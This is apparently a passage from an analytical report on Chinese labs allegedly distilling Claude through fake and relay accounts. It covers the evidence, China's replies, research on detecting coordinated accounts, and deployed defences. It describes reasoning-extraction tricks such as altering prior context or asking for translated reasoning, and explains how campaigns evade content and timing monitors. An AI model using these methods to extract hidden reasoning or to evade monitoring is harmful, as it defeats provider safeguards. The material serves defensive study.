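The US agencies recommend that providers look at patterns of use as well as totals, and watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, subscriptions with unusually heavy use for their price, and traffic on the scale of a large business. These signs would fit a campaign like Alibaba's at its peak, but would probably miss Moonshot's relay accounts, which were less active than many individual customers.

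### How reliable the figures are

Anthropic can only count the campaigns it detects, so the increase from 16 million exchanges in February to 151 million from Alibaba alone in September could mean that copying grew, that Anthropic got better at finding it, or both. The figures also don't show how many honest customers Anthropic investigated or banned.

The number of exchanges is also an imprecise measure of how much training material a campaign collected. When Claude works on a long programming task, the software around it may send dozens of requests, each repeating much of the earlier conversation. A campaign with 151 million exchanges could therefore yield far fewer separate tasks to train on. Zhipu made 3 million exchanges in ten days of June, most of them to clean up material it had already collected.

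Proxy networks also make it harder to attribute exchanges to one company. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi too, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it separated each company's requests. Attribution errors would affect the count for each company more than the conclusion that large-scale copying took place.

Anthropic hasn't published the raw data, so the public can't check its account. It has good reasons to withhold the data, because the logs contain private conversations and revealing how it detected one campaign would help later ones avoid detection. Anthropic says it has shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, so some people outside the company can test parts of its account. They haven't published their findings in enough detail for anyone else to do the same.

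The claims about relayed traffic may be easier to check. If Moonshot showed Claude's answers to Kimi customers, some may have saved them. Researchers could compare the saved answers with each model's usual output, without Anthropic's logs. This would be difficult if Kimi had already learned to write like Claude, but a sudden change in the answers at the times Anthropic describes would be good evidence.

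For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a story carried by AsiaOne, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They show Chinese organisations using increasingly sophisticated ways to train their models on the output of leading American ones. This makes it much harder to dismiss the accusations as invented, but a paper that describes training on Claude's answers doesn't show whether anyone used fake accounts to get them.

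Anthropic also benefits if people believe its claims. In February, it argued that people had wrongly taken progress by Chinese laboratories as evidence that US chip export restrictions were failing. It said that this progress depends heavily on copying American models, and that the restrictions remain necessary because both copying and training require advanced chips. Anthropic had supported the restrictions before it published any of the figures. Its June letter to the Senate committee that oversees export controls warned that copying would help China match the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model.

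Osmonbekov (2026), in Fortune, connects Anthropic's dispute with Alibaba to its planned share listing and asks whether a leading AI company can defend its advantage. Reports of theft may help Anthropic win government protection, but concern for its share price alone might have favored silence, because investors could wonder how long its models will stay ahead if rivals can copy them so cheaply.

The government's concern about China did not always help Anthropic. Two days after Anthropic sent the letter, the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest Mythos and Fable models, fearing that military intelligence users in China and elsewhere could get access to them. Freifeld reports that Anthropic responded by disabling the models worldwide.

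The US government can see intelligence reports and confidential company data that outsiders can't, so its agreement with Anthropic adds some weight to the accusations. How much depends on whether it had independent evidence or was partly repeating what the companies had told it, which neither the memo nor the advisory makes clear. The government also has its own interest in restricting Chinese technology companies. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes an analyst who says such beliefs are shaping US policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

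The evidence is strongest for the general claim that several Chinese laboratories have collected American models' answers in bulk through accounts they weren't entitled to use. Anthropic's figures for individual companies are less certain because outsiders can't reproduce them. Its claims about which answers were used to train which Chinese model are even harder to check because the training happened on another company's computers.

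### Replies from China

Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the June letter. It also hadn't replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, when the newspaper reported the accusation the next day (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The article quoted Tian Feng, former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation is common throughout the industry. Anthropic accused SenseTime as well three months later, so Tian's former employer has an interest in the dispute.

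Chinese officials have been more direct. The Chinese embassy called the White House's accusations in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. On 27 July, after American officials threatened to investigate and sanction Chinese companies, China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and applied a double standard (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The ministry's statement came 11 days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, and before Anthropic and the US agencies published their September reports.

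The ministry argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for copying to explain their quality, and that some already lead the world in certain skills. The timing is a fair objection to the idea that a Chinese laboratory waits for a finished American model and then copies all of it. It is less convincing against Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax redirected its traffic within a day of a new Claude release, while still training its own model. A laboratory can also use another company's answers to improve a few skills and develop the rest itself.

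The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the statement, notes that the ministry flatly denied distillation by Chinese companies while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries. In talks with the United States that month, Chinese officials also defended distillation as a standard technique, according to the Reuters story in AsiaOne.

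Distillation is standard, but that doesn't address the complaint about fake accounts and stolen cards. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so an American company can download one and train on its answers without deceiving anybody, as long as the licence allows it. The ministry didn't allege that American companies had used false identities to collect answers from Chinese models that weren't open to them, which would have been a closer comparison.

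Critics in the West responded to Anthropic's February disclosure by accusing it of hypocrisy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). Thousands of authors had accused Anthropic of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models, and in September 2025 it settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Anthropic also faced a case over scraping content from Reddit.

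This history weakens Anthropic's moral case, because the company is asking for protection against unauthorised use of its work after paying to settle similar complaints about its own conduct. It has no bearing on whether the accounts were fake or who controlled them, but it may make courts and lawmakers reluctant to give AI companies broad new rights over their models' answers. A rule against false identities, stolen cards and evading bans would be easier to defend, since it wouldn't depend on who deserves to own the text.

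## Experiments on finding coordinated accounts in AI traffic

Providers have said little about how they link the accounts in a distillation campaign, so outside researchers have built detectors and tested them on simulated campaigns. These detectors can find a large group of accounts working on one narrow subject, and some can use a few known fake accounts to find more. None has reliably found a small campaign in a large population of accounts without an initial clue.

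### Monitors that judge one account at a time

Early work on copying models through their answers mostly concerned image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "stop sign". *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) described a monitor that measures the distance between each new picture an account sends and the most similar earlier picture from that account with the same label. An honest customer's distances roughly follow a bell curve. Attackers of the time made many of their pictures by altering earlier ones in steps of a fixed size, so their distances bunched around a few values.

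PRADA measures the fit to a bell curve with a statistic called *W*, which runs from 0 to 1, and raises an alarm when *W* falls below a threshold. On a model that reads handwritten digits, it caught two attacks after 120 to 140 queries without flagging any simulated honest customer. It caught a third attack only after 5,560 queries. On a traffic-sign model, PRADA missed one of the four attacks when the threshold was set to avoid all false alarms.

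PRADA relied on attackers using artificial images. Experiments in *D-ADD* (2025) showed that it hardly reacts to natural photographs, even when up to 30% of them come from an unusual source. A distiller's prompts are ordinary text, so this approach would probably work just as poorly on them.

Using many fake accounts is a simpler way to evade PRADA, which compares an account's queries only with that account's earlier ones and waits until the account has made at least 100. Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker with enough accounts could avoid detection. Many of Moonshot's relay accounts would never have reached the minimum, since they averaged only 56 requests each over ten days.

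### Testing a whole batch of traffic

A provider can also ignore accounts and test whether a batch of traffic looks unusual as a whole. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects close together. They compare 1,500 incoming prompts with the same number of past honest ones, using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

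MMD² = average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within the honest batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both batches contain the same mix of subjects, the terms cancel and the result is close to zero. A cluster of unusual prompts raises the result, because those prompts resemble each other more than they resemble legitimate traffic.

Across 14 pairings of attack prompts with ordinary ones, the test flagged 0.3% of honest batches, 59% of batches with 5% attack prompts, and every batch with only attack prompts. A version of PRADA adapted to text did much worse, flagging 7.3% of honest batches, 19% of those with 5% attack prompts, and 78% of those with only attack prompts.

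Coordinated accounts are probably harder to detect in real traffic. Most of the honest prompts came from standard datasets, such as film reviews and questions about encyclopedia articles, whose subjects don't change from week to week. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran the same test on successive weeks of real conversations. The threshold was meant to give 1% false alarms, but the actual rate was 11.6%. People's interests shift with exams and the news, and a test for unusual batches can't distinguish such a shift from an attack.

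### Finding accounts that share an unusual subject

Khilar's own detectors look for a group of accounts whose prompts are unusual in the same way. They are meant for cases where payment, network and device data have failed to link the accounts, leaving the provider with only the prompts. The procedure has five steps:

1. Turn every prompt from the past week into an embedding.
2. Combine each account's embeddings into a topic fingerprint, and subtract what the previous four weeks of ordinary traffic would lead one to expect. An account that asks about popular subjects in the usual proportions ends up near zero.
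3. Compare the fingerprints of all accounts and pick out the group that deviates most strongly in a common direction.
4. Score the group. The score is high if its prompts concentrate on a broad subject without being near-duplicates of each other.
5. Raise an alarm if the score is higher than almost all the scores from past weeks.

Step 3 turned out to matter most. Let *yₐ* be the deviation of account *a* from ordinary traffic, written as a list of numbers. Khilar's original detector gave more weight to accounts with large deviations, so one honest student who only asked about chemistry could dominate the search. A later detector uses only the direction of each deviation:

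similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*yₐ* · *y_b*) / (|*yₐ*| |*y_b*|)

The direction-only detector scores the similarity between two accounts as 1 when they deviate in the same direction, however far, and 0 when their directions are unrelated. Suppose two accounts deviate towards mathematics by 8 and 2 units, while the student deviates towards chemistry by 30. The original detector would pick the student, but the direction-only detector would pick the two mathematics accounts because they have a similarity of 1 with each other and 0 with the student.

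Khilar tested the detectors on WildChat, a public log of people's conversations with ChatGPT, counting each anonymised network address as an account. After developing the detectors on about a million messages, Khilar fixed their design and ran them once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. Khilar replaced 50 honest accounts in each sample with simulated colluding ones, which together sent about 1,640 prompts a week, or 33 each, so that none was busier than a typical user. A campaign counted as caught only if it triggered an alarm and the same sample without the campaign did not.

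| Traffic in the sample | Weighted by size | Direction only | Up to 20 candidate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Simple campaign of generated mathematics problems | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Partly disguised campaign | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Campaign designed to be as hard to detect as possible | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Honest benchmarking from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
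| Honest benchmarking from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

For comparison, monitors that judged accounts separately caught at most 1% of simple campaigns during development. The 2% false-alarm rate is the share of campaign-free samples that set off an alarm, not the share of honest accounts flagged. This rate is uncertain because all the false alarms came from two or three of the 17 weeks.

The direction-only detector was the only one that still caught partly disguised campaigns. It caught 50 to 57% of them in three runs, 89% with a different embedding model, and 96% in larger samples of 260 to 469 accounts. The two embedding models are closely related, so the 89% result is not a fully independent check.

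The benchmarking rows show that a customer who tests a model on a standard set of mathematics problems from several accounts looks much like a copier collecting answers to such problems. Better software may not fix this. Khilar designed the score to recognise generated data, but it reacted just as strongly to problems that people wrote. The detectors respond to groups of accounts that concentrate on topics most users rarely ask about.

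Detection rates depend heavily on a campaign's subject. During development, the size-weighted detector caught 93% of mathematics campaigns, 62% of coding campaigns and 1% of campaigns that used a broad mix of instructions. Most of the campaigns that Anthropic reported targeted coding and agentic skills. Coding is probably a much larger part of ordinary API traffic than of WildChat, so these campaigns might stand out less than Khilar's did. But Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, and Khilar's detector caught 94% of simulated campaigns that put the same text before each prompt.

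The detectors also need a baseline of ordinary traffic to set their thresholds. When the baseline weeks already contained a campaign, the direction-only detector's success rate fell from 98% to 32%, and the others did worse. Khilar recommends keeping a separate, frozen copy of old traffic for comparison, but in a test with the size-weighted detector, this recovered only part of the loss. The US agencies date the copying of American models back to late 2024, so a provider may need traffic from before then to have clean data.

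### Two limits on any detector

Khilar uses two standard mathematical results to explain when a campaign can be caught. Suppose honest groups that behave exactly like the campaign appear in a share *π* of ordinary weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share *α* of ordinary weeks. Then:

probability of catching the campaign ≤ *α* / *π*

This is because the detector can't distinguish a week with the campaign from a week with the honest group, so it fires with the same probability *P* in both. If a share *π* of ordinary weeks contain such an honest group, these groups alone cause false alarms in a share *πP* of ordinary weeks, which must not exceed the false-alarm limit *α*. With a limit of 1%, a provider that sees such a group one week in five can catch at most 5% of campaigns. If it sees one every other week, it can catch at most 2%.

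The bound applies only to groups that look identical in everything the detector uses. An honest benchmarking company and a copier may send the same prompts but have very different payment records. A detector can therefore avoid the limit by using other evidence, but not by analyzing the same prompts in a more sophisticated way.

The other result applies when the campaign differs slightly from honest traffic. A provider can add up weak evidence over several weeks, and even the best possible test needs on average about:

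ln(1/*α*) / *D* weeks

Here *α* is the accepted chance of a false alarm at any time during the watch, and *D* measures how much evidence an average week provides. If an alarm fires with probability *q* in a campaign week and *f* in an ordinary week, then:

*D* = *q* ln(*q*/*f*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *f*))

An alarm that fires in 1% of ordinary weeks and 50% of campaign weeks has a *D* of 1.61 and takes about three weeks to reach an overall *α* of 1%. If it fires in only 10% of campaign weeks, *D* is 0.14 and the wait is about 32 weeks. The Alibaba campaign in Anthropic's June letter lasted 45 days, so the weaker alarm would probably have identified it months after it ended.

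Acting on the first weekly alarm is faster than waiting for Khilar's cumulative test, but less reliable. On the later WildChat weeks, a quarter of the simulated 16-week periods without a campaign produced at least one false alarm. The cumulative test avoids this problem, but it limits how much evidence any one week can add, so it took three weeks to confirm even a simple mathematics campaign.

### What the copier keeps

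A detector can still be useful if avoiding it forces a copier to collect worse data. To measure this, Khilar trained small student models on the prompts and answers that each campaign would have collected, then tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One student, with 360 million parameters, solved 3.5% of the problems before training. Training on 3,000 prompts from a simple campaign raised its score by 10.4 percentage points. The most successful campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4 points, 42% as much.

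Late detection left the copier with most of the benefit. By the time the cumulative test confirmed the simple campaign, this student would have gained 12.7 points, compared with 15.9 from a campaign of 10,000 prompts.

Hiding also didn't reduce the student's gains when the student was already fairly capable. A slightly larger model, which started at about 34%, gained 9.8 points from 100 mathematics prompts and no more from 900. It apparently needed examples of how to present its answers more than new skills, and partly disguised campaigns improved it just as much. The companies accused of copying have far stronger models than either of these, but they also want much harder skills. Khilar's results don't show whether hiding would reduce those companies' gains.

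The 4.4-point gain also amounts to only 18 of the 400 test problems, and the answers came from existing datasets and chat logs rather than from a model the simulated copier queried.

### Small campaigns in large populations

The 50 colluding accounts made up between 14% and 50% of each sample, far more than a real campaign would. To test smaller shares, Khilar kept the campaign the same size and added honest accounts pooled from throughout the year. The size-weighted detector found every campaign when colluders were 20% of accounts and none when they were 0.5%.

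The campaign was still distinctive in the larger population. When Khilar gave the scoring step the correct 50 accounts, their score passed the threshold every time. But the software had picked other groups to score, because the added honest accounts formed more groups that stood out.

Scoring up to 20 candidate groups found at least 93% of undisguised campaigns, even among 10,000 accounts. The threshold for that result was chosen using the test data, which a provider wouldn't have. The best threshold a provider could have set in advance raised false alarms 5% of the time instead of 1%. Khilar found no usable detector when colluders made up 2.5% of accounts or less.

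In the earlier example of a provider with 25,000 fake accounts among 10 million, the share of fakes is 0.25%, a tenth of that level. Among new accounts alone, the share is 2%, still too low. A provider could narrow the search further, for instance to new accounts that send mostly automated requests, but nobody has shown how well Khilar's method would work on such a group.

The method did much better when it was given 30% of the colluding accounts to start with. It then recovered 96 to 100% of all colluding accounts in populations of 2,500 to 10,000. Khilar told the software how many accounts the campaign had, which a provider would have to guess.

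### What the timing of requests adds

Timing can also connect requests from the same campaign. SynchroTrap, the Facebook system described earlier, looked for accounts that acted at the same time. Khilar's timing study instead looks mainly for accounts that take turns. Suppose eight programs share 40 accounts, and each program waits for an answer before it sends its next request. No more than eight requests are in progress at once, and whenever one account stops sending requests, another soon starts.

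To measure this, let *Xᵢ* be the number of requests that account *i* has in progress at a given moment, and *N* the total for all the accounts:

*R* = variance of *N* / sum of the variances of all the *Xᵢ*

For independent customers, *R* is about 1. If each of the eight programs is busy 80% of the time and picks accounts at random, *R* is about 0.2, because the total hardly changes while individual accounts switch on and off.

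This pattern is most useful for finding the rest of a campaign after a provider has identified some of its accounts. Khilar's software uses these known accounts as seeds and ranks all the others by one of three signs: they are busy when the seeds are idle, they start just after a seed's answer ends, or they are busy at the same time as the seeds. To choose a sign, the software leaves out some of the seeds and tests which sign best recovers them.

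Khilar tested this on three hours of logs from Chutes, a public service that runs AI models for its customers. Each hour had between 1,611 and 3,069 active accounts, and Khilar added simulated groups to them. Given 20% of a group's accounts as seeds, the software ranked the rest with an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00 within 20 minutes for four kinds of group. In a separate live test, the remaining accounts were harder to identify when groups kept using one account for longer, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.81.

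These scores are good, but at a large provider many unrelated accounts would still rank above campaign accounts. With an AUC of 0.95, an average of 5% of unrelated accounts rank above a given campaign account, which is about 150 accounts out of 3,000 or 50,000 out of a million. The provider would need other evidence, such as payment records or prompts, to decide which of the top-ranked accounts to ban.

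Searching without seeds worked much less well and failed to find the simulated campaign in any of the three hours. Such a search needs about 2.8 times as long as Khilar had estimated from simulations, because real traffic was noisier. The time needed also grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a provider with millions of customers would have to wait much longer than one like Chutes.

The search found a real group of 46 accounts that nobody had planted. In one hour, each account completed between 183 and 191 requests, almost all to the same model. If the requests had been distributed at random, the busiest and quietest accounts would typically have differed by about 60 requests. The even split strongly suggests that one program was giving each account a request in turn. In a later search limited to busier accounts, Khilar found a similar group of 56.

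Nobody outside Chutes can tell what these groups were doing. They may have been resellers, companies with several accounts or something less legitimate. Another 16 accounts, each using a different model, made exactly 273 requests each, which looks like somebody comparing models. Khilar concludes that timing can show that accounts share machinery but "not why".

An alarm with no other support is therefore weak evidence of copying. Even a perfect search for shared machinery has a precision of only *c* / (*c* + *b*), where *c* is the number of active copying groups and *b* is the number of active honest groups with shared machinery. With ten honest groups for each copying group, the precision is 9%. Chutes had about one group taking turns per hour for every few thousand active accounts. At the same rate, a provider with a million active accounts would have several hundred groups to investigate.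 The rate may be lower at a provider that verifies its customers.

Running an experiment can give a provider stronger evidence that suspicious accounts are connected. Khilar's version delays the end of randomly chosen answers by 150 milliseconds. If one program controls two accounts, a delayed answer on one also delays the program's next request on the other. Because the provider chose the delays at random, it can calculate how often the pattern would appear by chance. In live tests, the method connected accounts in several simulated groups and raised no false alarms among simulated human users. But irregular timing in the client's software can make the effect harder to detect, and this method too would connect the accounts of an honest company.

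Timing tests can fail to detect coordinated accounts if each one behaves like an independent customer. Khilar simulated a copier who knew how all the tests worked. When accounts had tight request quotas and the copier could run only a few programs at once, avoiding detection slowed the copier by 39 to 45%. With generous quotas, the copier lost almost no speed. Usage limits may therefore make timing evidence more useful, as well as capping how much each account can collect.

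Khilar wrote both studies alone, and no other team appears to have repeated them yet. The code and the predictions Khilar wrote down before each experiment are public. In the content study, 74 of 184 predictions failed, as did 16 of 68 in the timing study. Publishing the failures makes selective reporting less likely, but other researchers still need to test the detectors, preferably on a provider's own logs.

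### Why relayed traffic is hardest to detect

Khilar's hidden campaigns were short of prompts that were both useful and natural. A company that relays its own customers' requests doesn't have this problem, because real people write the prompts. If the requests on each relaying account look just like an ordinary customer's, the *α*/*π* bound means a content monitor has almost no chance of detecting those accounts.

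Request volume is unlikely to help either, because Moonshot's relay accounts sent about as few requests as the colluding accounts in Khilar's simulations. Timing reveals a relay that assigns requests to its accounts in strict rotation, as the two groups on Chutes seem to have done. But if a relay forwards requests as they arrive and assigns them to accounts at random, its accounts have the same timing as independent users.

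A relay may still leave evidence in its prompts. An account that carries requests from many people may switch between subjects, languages or writing styles more than one person would. A company that forwards only its most valuable requests will send an unusual mix. Nobody knows yet whether these differences are large enough to detect. Khilar did not simulate relays in the content study and considers simulating them the most important experiment still to do.

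### Measuring a detector without knowing who is copying

Providers may find it hard to measure how well a detector works because no public dataset shows which AI customers were really copying a model. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, therefore created a synthetic dataset by simulating a provider whose users included honest customers and eight kinds of abuser, including distillers. A detector made of decision trees then learned to recognise malicious sessions from features such as request volume, timing, range of subjects and shared network addresses.

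Lee measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages the detector's precision as it catches a growing share of the malicious sessions. A perfect detector scores 1, while random guessing scores about the same as the share of malicious sessions. Lee graded the same detector against three sets of labels:

| Labels used to grade the detector | Sessions labelled malicious | AUPRC | Share caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
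|---|---|---|---|
| The truth, known only to the simulator | 3.22% | 0.993 | 99% |
| Cases confirmed by a delayed investigation | 0.70% | 0.609 | 80% |
| Labels that a working security team would have | 1.47% | 0.313 | 38% |

The detector looks worse in the lower rows largely because many malicious sessions have no label. Suppose it correctly flags 100 distillation sessions, but investigators confirm only ten. The other 90 count as false positives, so its measured precision is 10% when its true precision is 100%. A team that relied on this measurement might abandon a detector that works.

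Providers can also overestimate a new detector if their labels come mostly from their existing detection rules. Campaigns that those rules miss never appear in the providers' records, so a new detector that misses the same campaigns will seem to catch nearly everything.

Lee's main results are for all kinds of abuse together. For distillation alone, the AUPRC against the true labels was 0.794. The share of sessions that were malicious was fairly high. At a 1% false-positive rate, 77% of flagged sessions were malicious, but that would have dropped to about 20% if only 0.25% of all sessions had been malicious.

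The size of the gap between 0.993 and 0.313 depends on assumptions Lee set by hand. In the simulation, investigators label only 10% of distillation sessions, typically after 90 days. Anthropic's bans, which often come within two hours, suggest a real provider may label some campaigns much sooner, but the share it never notices is unknown.

The near-perfect score is also too optimistic. Lee gave the simulated accounts common signs of abuse, such as shared addresses and unusually wide coverage of a subject, and the detector then learned to look for those signs. Lee acknowledges this circularity but doesn't estimate how much it raised the score. The simulated distillation campaigns were also small, averaging about 12 accounts.

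A provider could get a fairer measurement by investigating a random sample of accounts, including ones its detector did not flag. This would be slow and expensive. If 0.25% of accounts were fake, 10,000 full investigations would uncover only about 25 fake accounts.

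## Deployed defences that limit what each account can extract

A provider that misses some fake accounts can still reduce how much each one collects. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic described three layers of defence that do this and said they had cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The layers mainly protect Claude's reasoning traces. A provider can also alter its answers so that a model trained on them learns less, but this has worked poorly in published experiments.

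### Locking the reasoning trace

API customers receive Claude's reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks". A customer's software can't read a block, but sends it back with the next message so that Claude can build on its earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic, distillers could get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it by changing the conversation that came before a block.

Anthropic's first layer, preserved thinking, checks for such changes. It ties each block to everything before it, including the developer's standing instructions, the list of tools Claude may use and all earlier messages. If any of these has changed when the block comes back, the request fails. A developer can choose to have the block discarded instead, and Claude then answers without that reasoning.

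Blocks are also tied to particular models. Claude Opus 5.5 can't read blocks from Claude Fable 5.1, for example, so a distiller can't extract a stronger model's reasoning by passing its blocks to a weaker one with fewer safeguards.

On four recent models, only the account that produced a block, or an account linked to it, can use it. A distiller who has saved encrypted transcripts therefore can't just open new accounts after a ban and keep extracting from those transcripts. Anthropic can also discard blocks from accounts that are no longer in good standing, so a banned distiller may lose some of the saved material as well as the account.

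Preserved thinking at first applied only to API accounts created on or after 31 August, so it did not affect existing fake accounts. Anthropic extended it to every account on 9 November, when it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only on those two models.

Anyone who pays can still get ordinary answers. For example, DeepSeek didn't need reasoning traces to use Claude as a grader, so preserved thinking wouldn't have stopped it.

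### Blocking attempts and charging for them

The second layer is a classifier that blocks attempts to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. 许 reports that it works in two stages and has caught several new tricks, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. In a two-stage system, a fast program usually screens everything and a slower one rechecks what it flags, which reduces false alarms.

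Anthropic reports a false-positive rate of under 0.1% for the classifier, close to that of its safeguards against helping with biological weapons. That rate doesn't show how many extraction attempts get through, because a classifier that never flagged anything would have a false-positive rate of zero.

For accounts that keep trying, the third layer is tighter usage limits and charges for blocked requests. In June, according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, customers paid nothing in most cases when Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request and a weaker model answered instead. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* show that since 24 September customers have had to pay for some refusals that arrive before any output. The charge applies to biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction, three categories where the company measures few false positives.

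The charges for blocked prompts are small. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens of input, so a blocked prompt of 1,000 tokens would cost 0.4 cents and a coding prompt of 20,000 tokens would cost 8 cents. If Anthropic had blocked and charged for 12,000 requests from the laboratory that was testing extraction techniques, it would have charged the laboratory between $48 and $960. A million blocked coding prompts would cost $80,000, which might discourage a small reseller but probably not a large company.

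Rapid bans could make a campaign much more expensive. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack. On Alibaba's busiest day, about 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges, or roughly 70 per account every two hours. If Anthropic had banned every account after two hours, Alibaba would have needed 42,000 accounts to collect as much in a day. Verifying that many accounts would have cost about $11,000 with 26-cent text-message checks, or about $1.3 million with $30 identity checks.

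That is the most favourable case, since Anthropic says only that some of its bans were this fast. The "tens of thousands" of bans might also cover only one or two large operations, since the campaigns Anthropic reported in February and June used about 49,000 fake accounts in total.

### What the 90 to 99% counts

Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's measure, the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract, is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". This measure doesn't count ordinary answers, so it would indicate complete success even if a distiller gave up on reasoning traces and collected the same number of ordinary answers.

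The evidence is early, as Anthropic says, because the announcement came only six weeks after preserved thinking began and 18 days after the new charges, so distillers had had little time to adapt. For comparison, Twitter's purge of fake accounts lost much of its effect within two weeks. The measured amount would also fall if a distiller found a method that Anthropic didn't notice.

Cutting the 770,609 exchanges that Zhipu made to collect reasoning traces by 90 to 99% would leave about 7,700 to 77,000. Researchers commonly train small models on data sets of this size, but a laboratory trying to improve a leading model would probably want more.

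### What a student learns from summaries

Anthropic tested how much full reasoning traces help a distiller. It trained student models on reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems to fix. 许 reports that a student trained on full traces scored 80.4%, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries.

Hiding the full trace made the copy worse. The student trained on summaries solved 43 fewer problems than the one trained on full traces, though it still solved more than two thirds of them. Customers can request summaries of Claude's reasoning through the API, so a distiller may get much of the benefit of training on full traces without breaking the encryption.

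The size of the benefit depends on how well the student model scored before this training, which 许 doesn't report. The table shows the result for three invented starting scores.

| Score before distillation | Gain from full traces | Gain from summaries | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40.4 points | 31.8 points | 79% |
| 60% | 20.4 points | 11.8 points | 58% |
| 70% | 10.4 points | 1.8 points | 17% |

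Summaries gave a student that started at 40% most of the benefit of the full traces, but gave almost no benefit to one that started at 70%. Chinese laboratories already have strong coding models, so the lower rows may be closer to their situation, but that would also mean they had less to gain from distillation.

### Altering the answers

Hiding the reasoning leaves the final answer intact. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested defences that change the whole response before the customer receives it. A 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family answered 10,000 prompts on mathematics, coding and general tasks. A smaller Qwen model then trained on the answers, either as they were or after one of nine alterations:

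- Another model paraphrased the answers, at three strengths.
- The teacher gave deliberately wrong but plausible answers to 5%, 15% or 30% of the prompts.
- The provider removed the working and returned only the result.
- The provider cut answers off at 512 or 1,024 tokens.

Jiang tested every student on mathematics, coding and conversation, and calculated:

distillation effectiveness = student's score with the defence / student's score without it

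A value near 1 means the defence had almost no effect. Of the 27 results (nine defences on three tests), 26 were between 0.93 and 1.03. The exception was removing the working, which lowered the mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4%, an effectiveness of 0.46.

Paraphrasing made no consistent difference. At full strength, the student solved eight more of the 500 mathematics problems than it did with no defence, probably by chance. When 30% of the answers were wrong, its conversation score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, while its coding score rose slightly. An honest customer would have received the same wrong answers, so this defence would damage the provider's product more than the copy.

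The experiment doesn't measure how much the teacher taught the students, because its formula compares only students that trained on the teacher's answers. Jiang deliberately chose a student that was already capable, and if it had little left to learn from this teacher, most defences would score near 1 however well they worked. Removing the working from the teacher's answers may also have harmed a skill the student already had, by training it to state results without calculating them. A distiller who noticed this could leave those examples out.

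Removing the working didn't lower the coding score of Jiang's student model, but summarising Claude's reasoning lowered the score of Anthropic's student model by 8.6 points. The tasks were very different. Jiang's coding test involves writing short Python functions, where the finished code shows most of the reasoning. To fix a bug in a large program, a model has to decide which files to read and what to try next, and the final code doesn't record those decisions.

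### Antidistillation sampling

A provider can also interfere earlier, as the model chooses each word. Savani and colleagues proposed this in 2025 under the name antidistillation sampling. In outline, the teacher picks its next token with a probability proportional to:

*p*(token) × exp(*λ* × *h*(token))

Here *p* is the token's ordinary probability, *h* is an estimate of the harm that training on that token would do to a student model, and *λ* sets the strength of the defence. At *λ* = 0, the teacher model generates text normally.

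The provider estimates *h* using a proxy, a small model that stands in for the student. It copies the proxy and shifts the copy's parameters slightly in the direction that makes it worse at some task. A token gets a high *h* if the worsened copy assigns it a higher probability than the original proxy does, because training on such a token should push a student in the same direction.

Suppose the teacher would normally choose one word with 60% probability, a second with 30% and a third with 10%. If *λ* × *h* is 1 for the second word and 0 for the others, the second word's probability rises to about 54% and the first's falls to about 40%. The text may still make sense to a reader, but over thousands of answers the changes should add up to worse training data.

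The defence also makes the teacher less accurate. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on school mathematics problems, the student loses roughly 40% of its accuracy when the teacher loses 20%. No provider could sell a model that had lost a fifth of its accuracy, so it could use the method only on accounts it already suspected. The method's success would then depend on how well the provider could identify those accounts.

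Libon and colleagues also show that the student's loss depends on what the experimenter lets the attacker do. They describe an attacker by three things:

- The query budget is the number of requests it can send.
- The data budget is the number of different prompts it has.
- The interface profile is what the API lets it send, what the provider does to the response, and what comes back.

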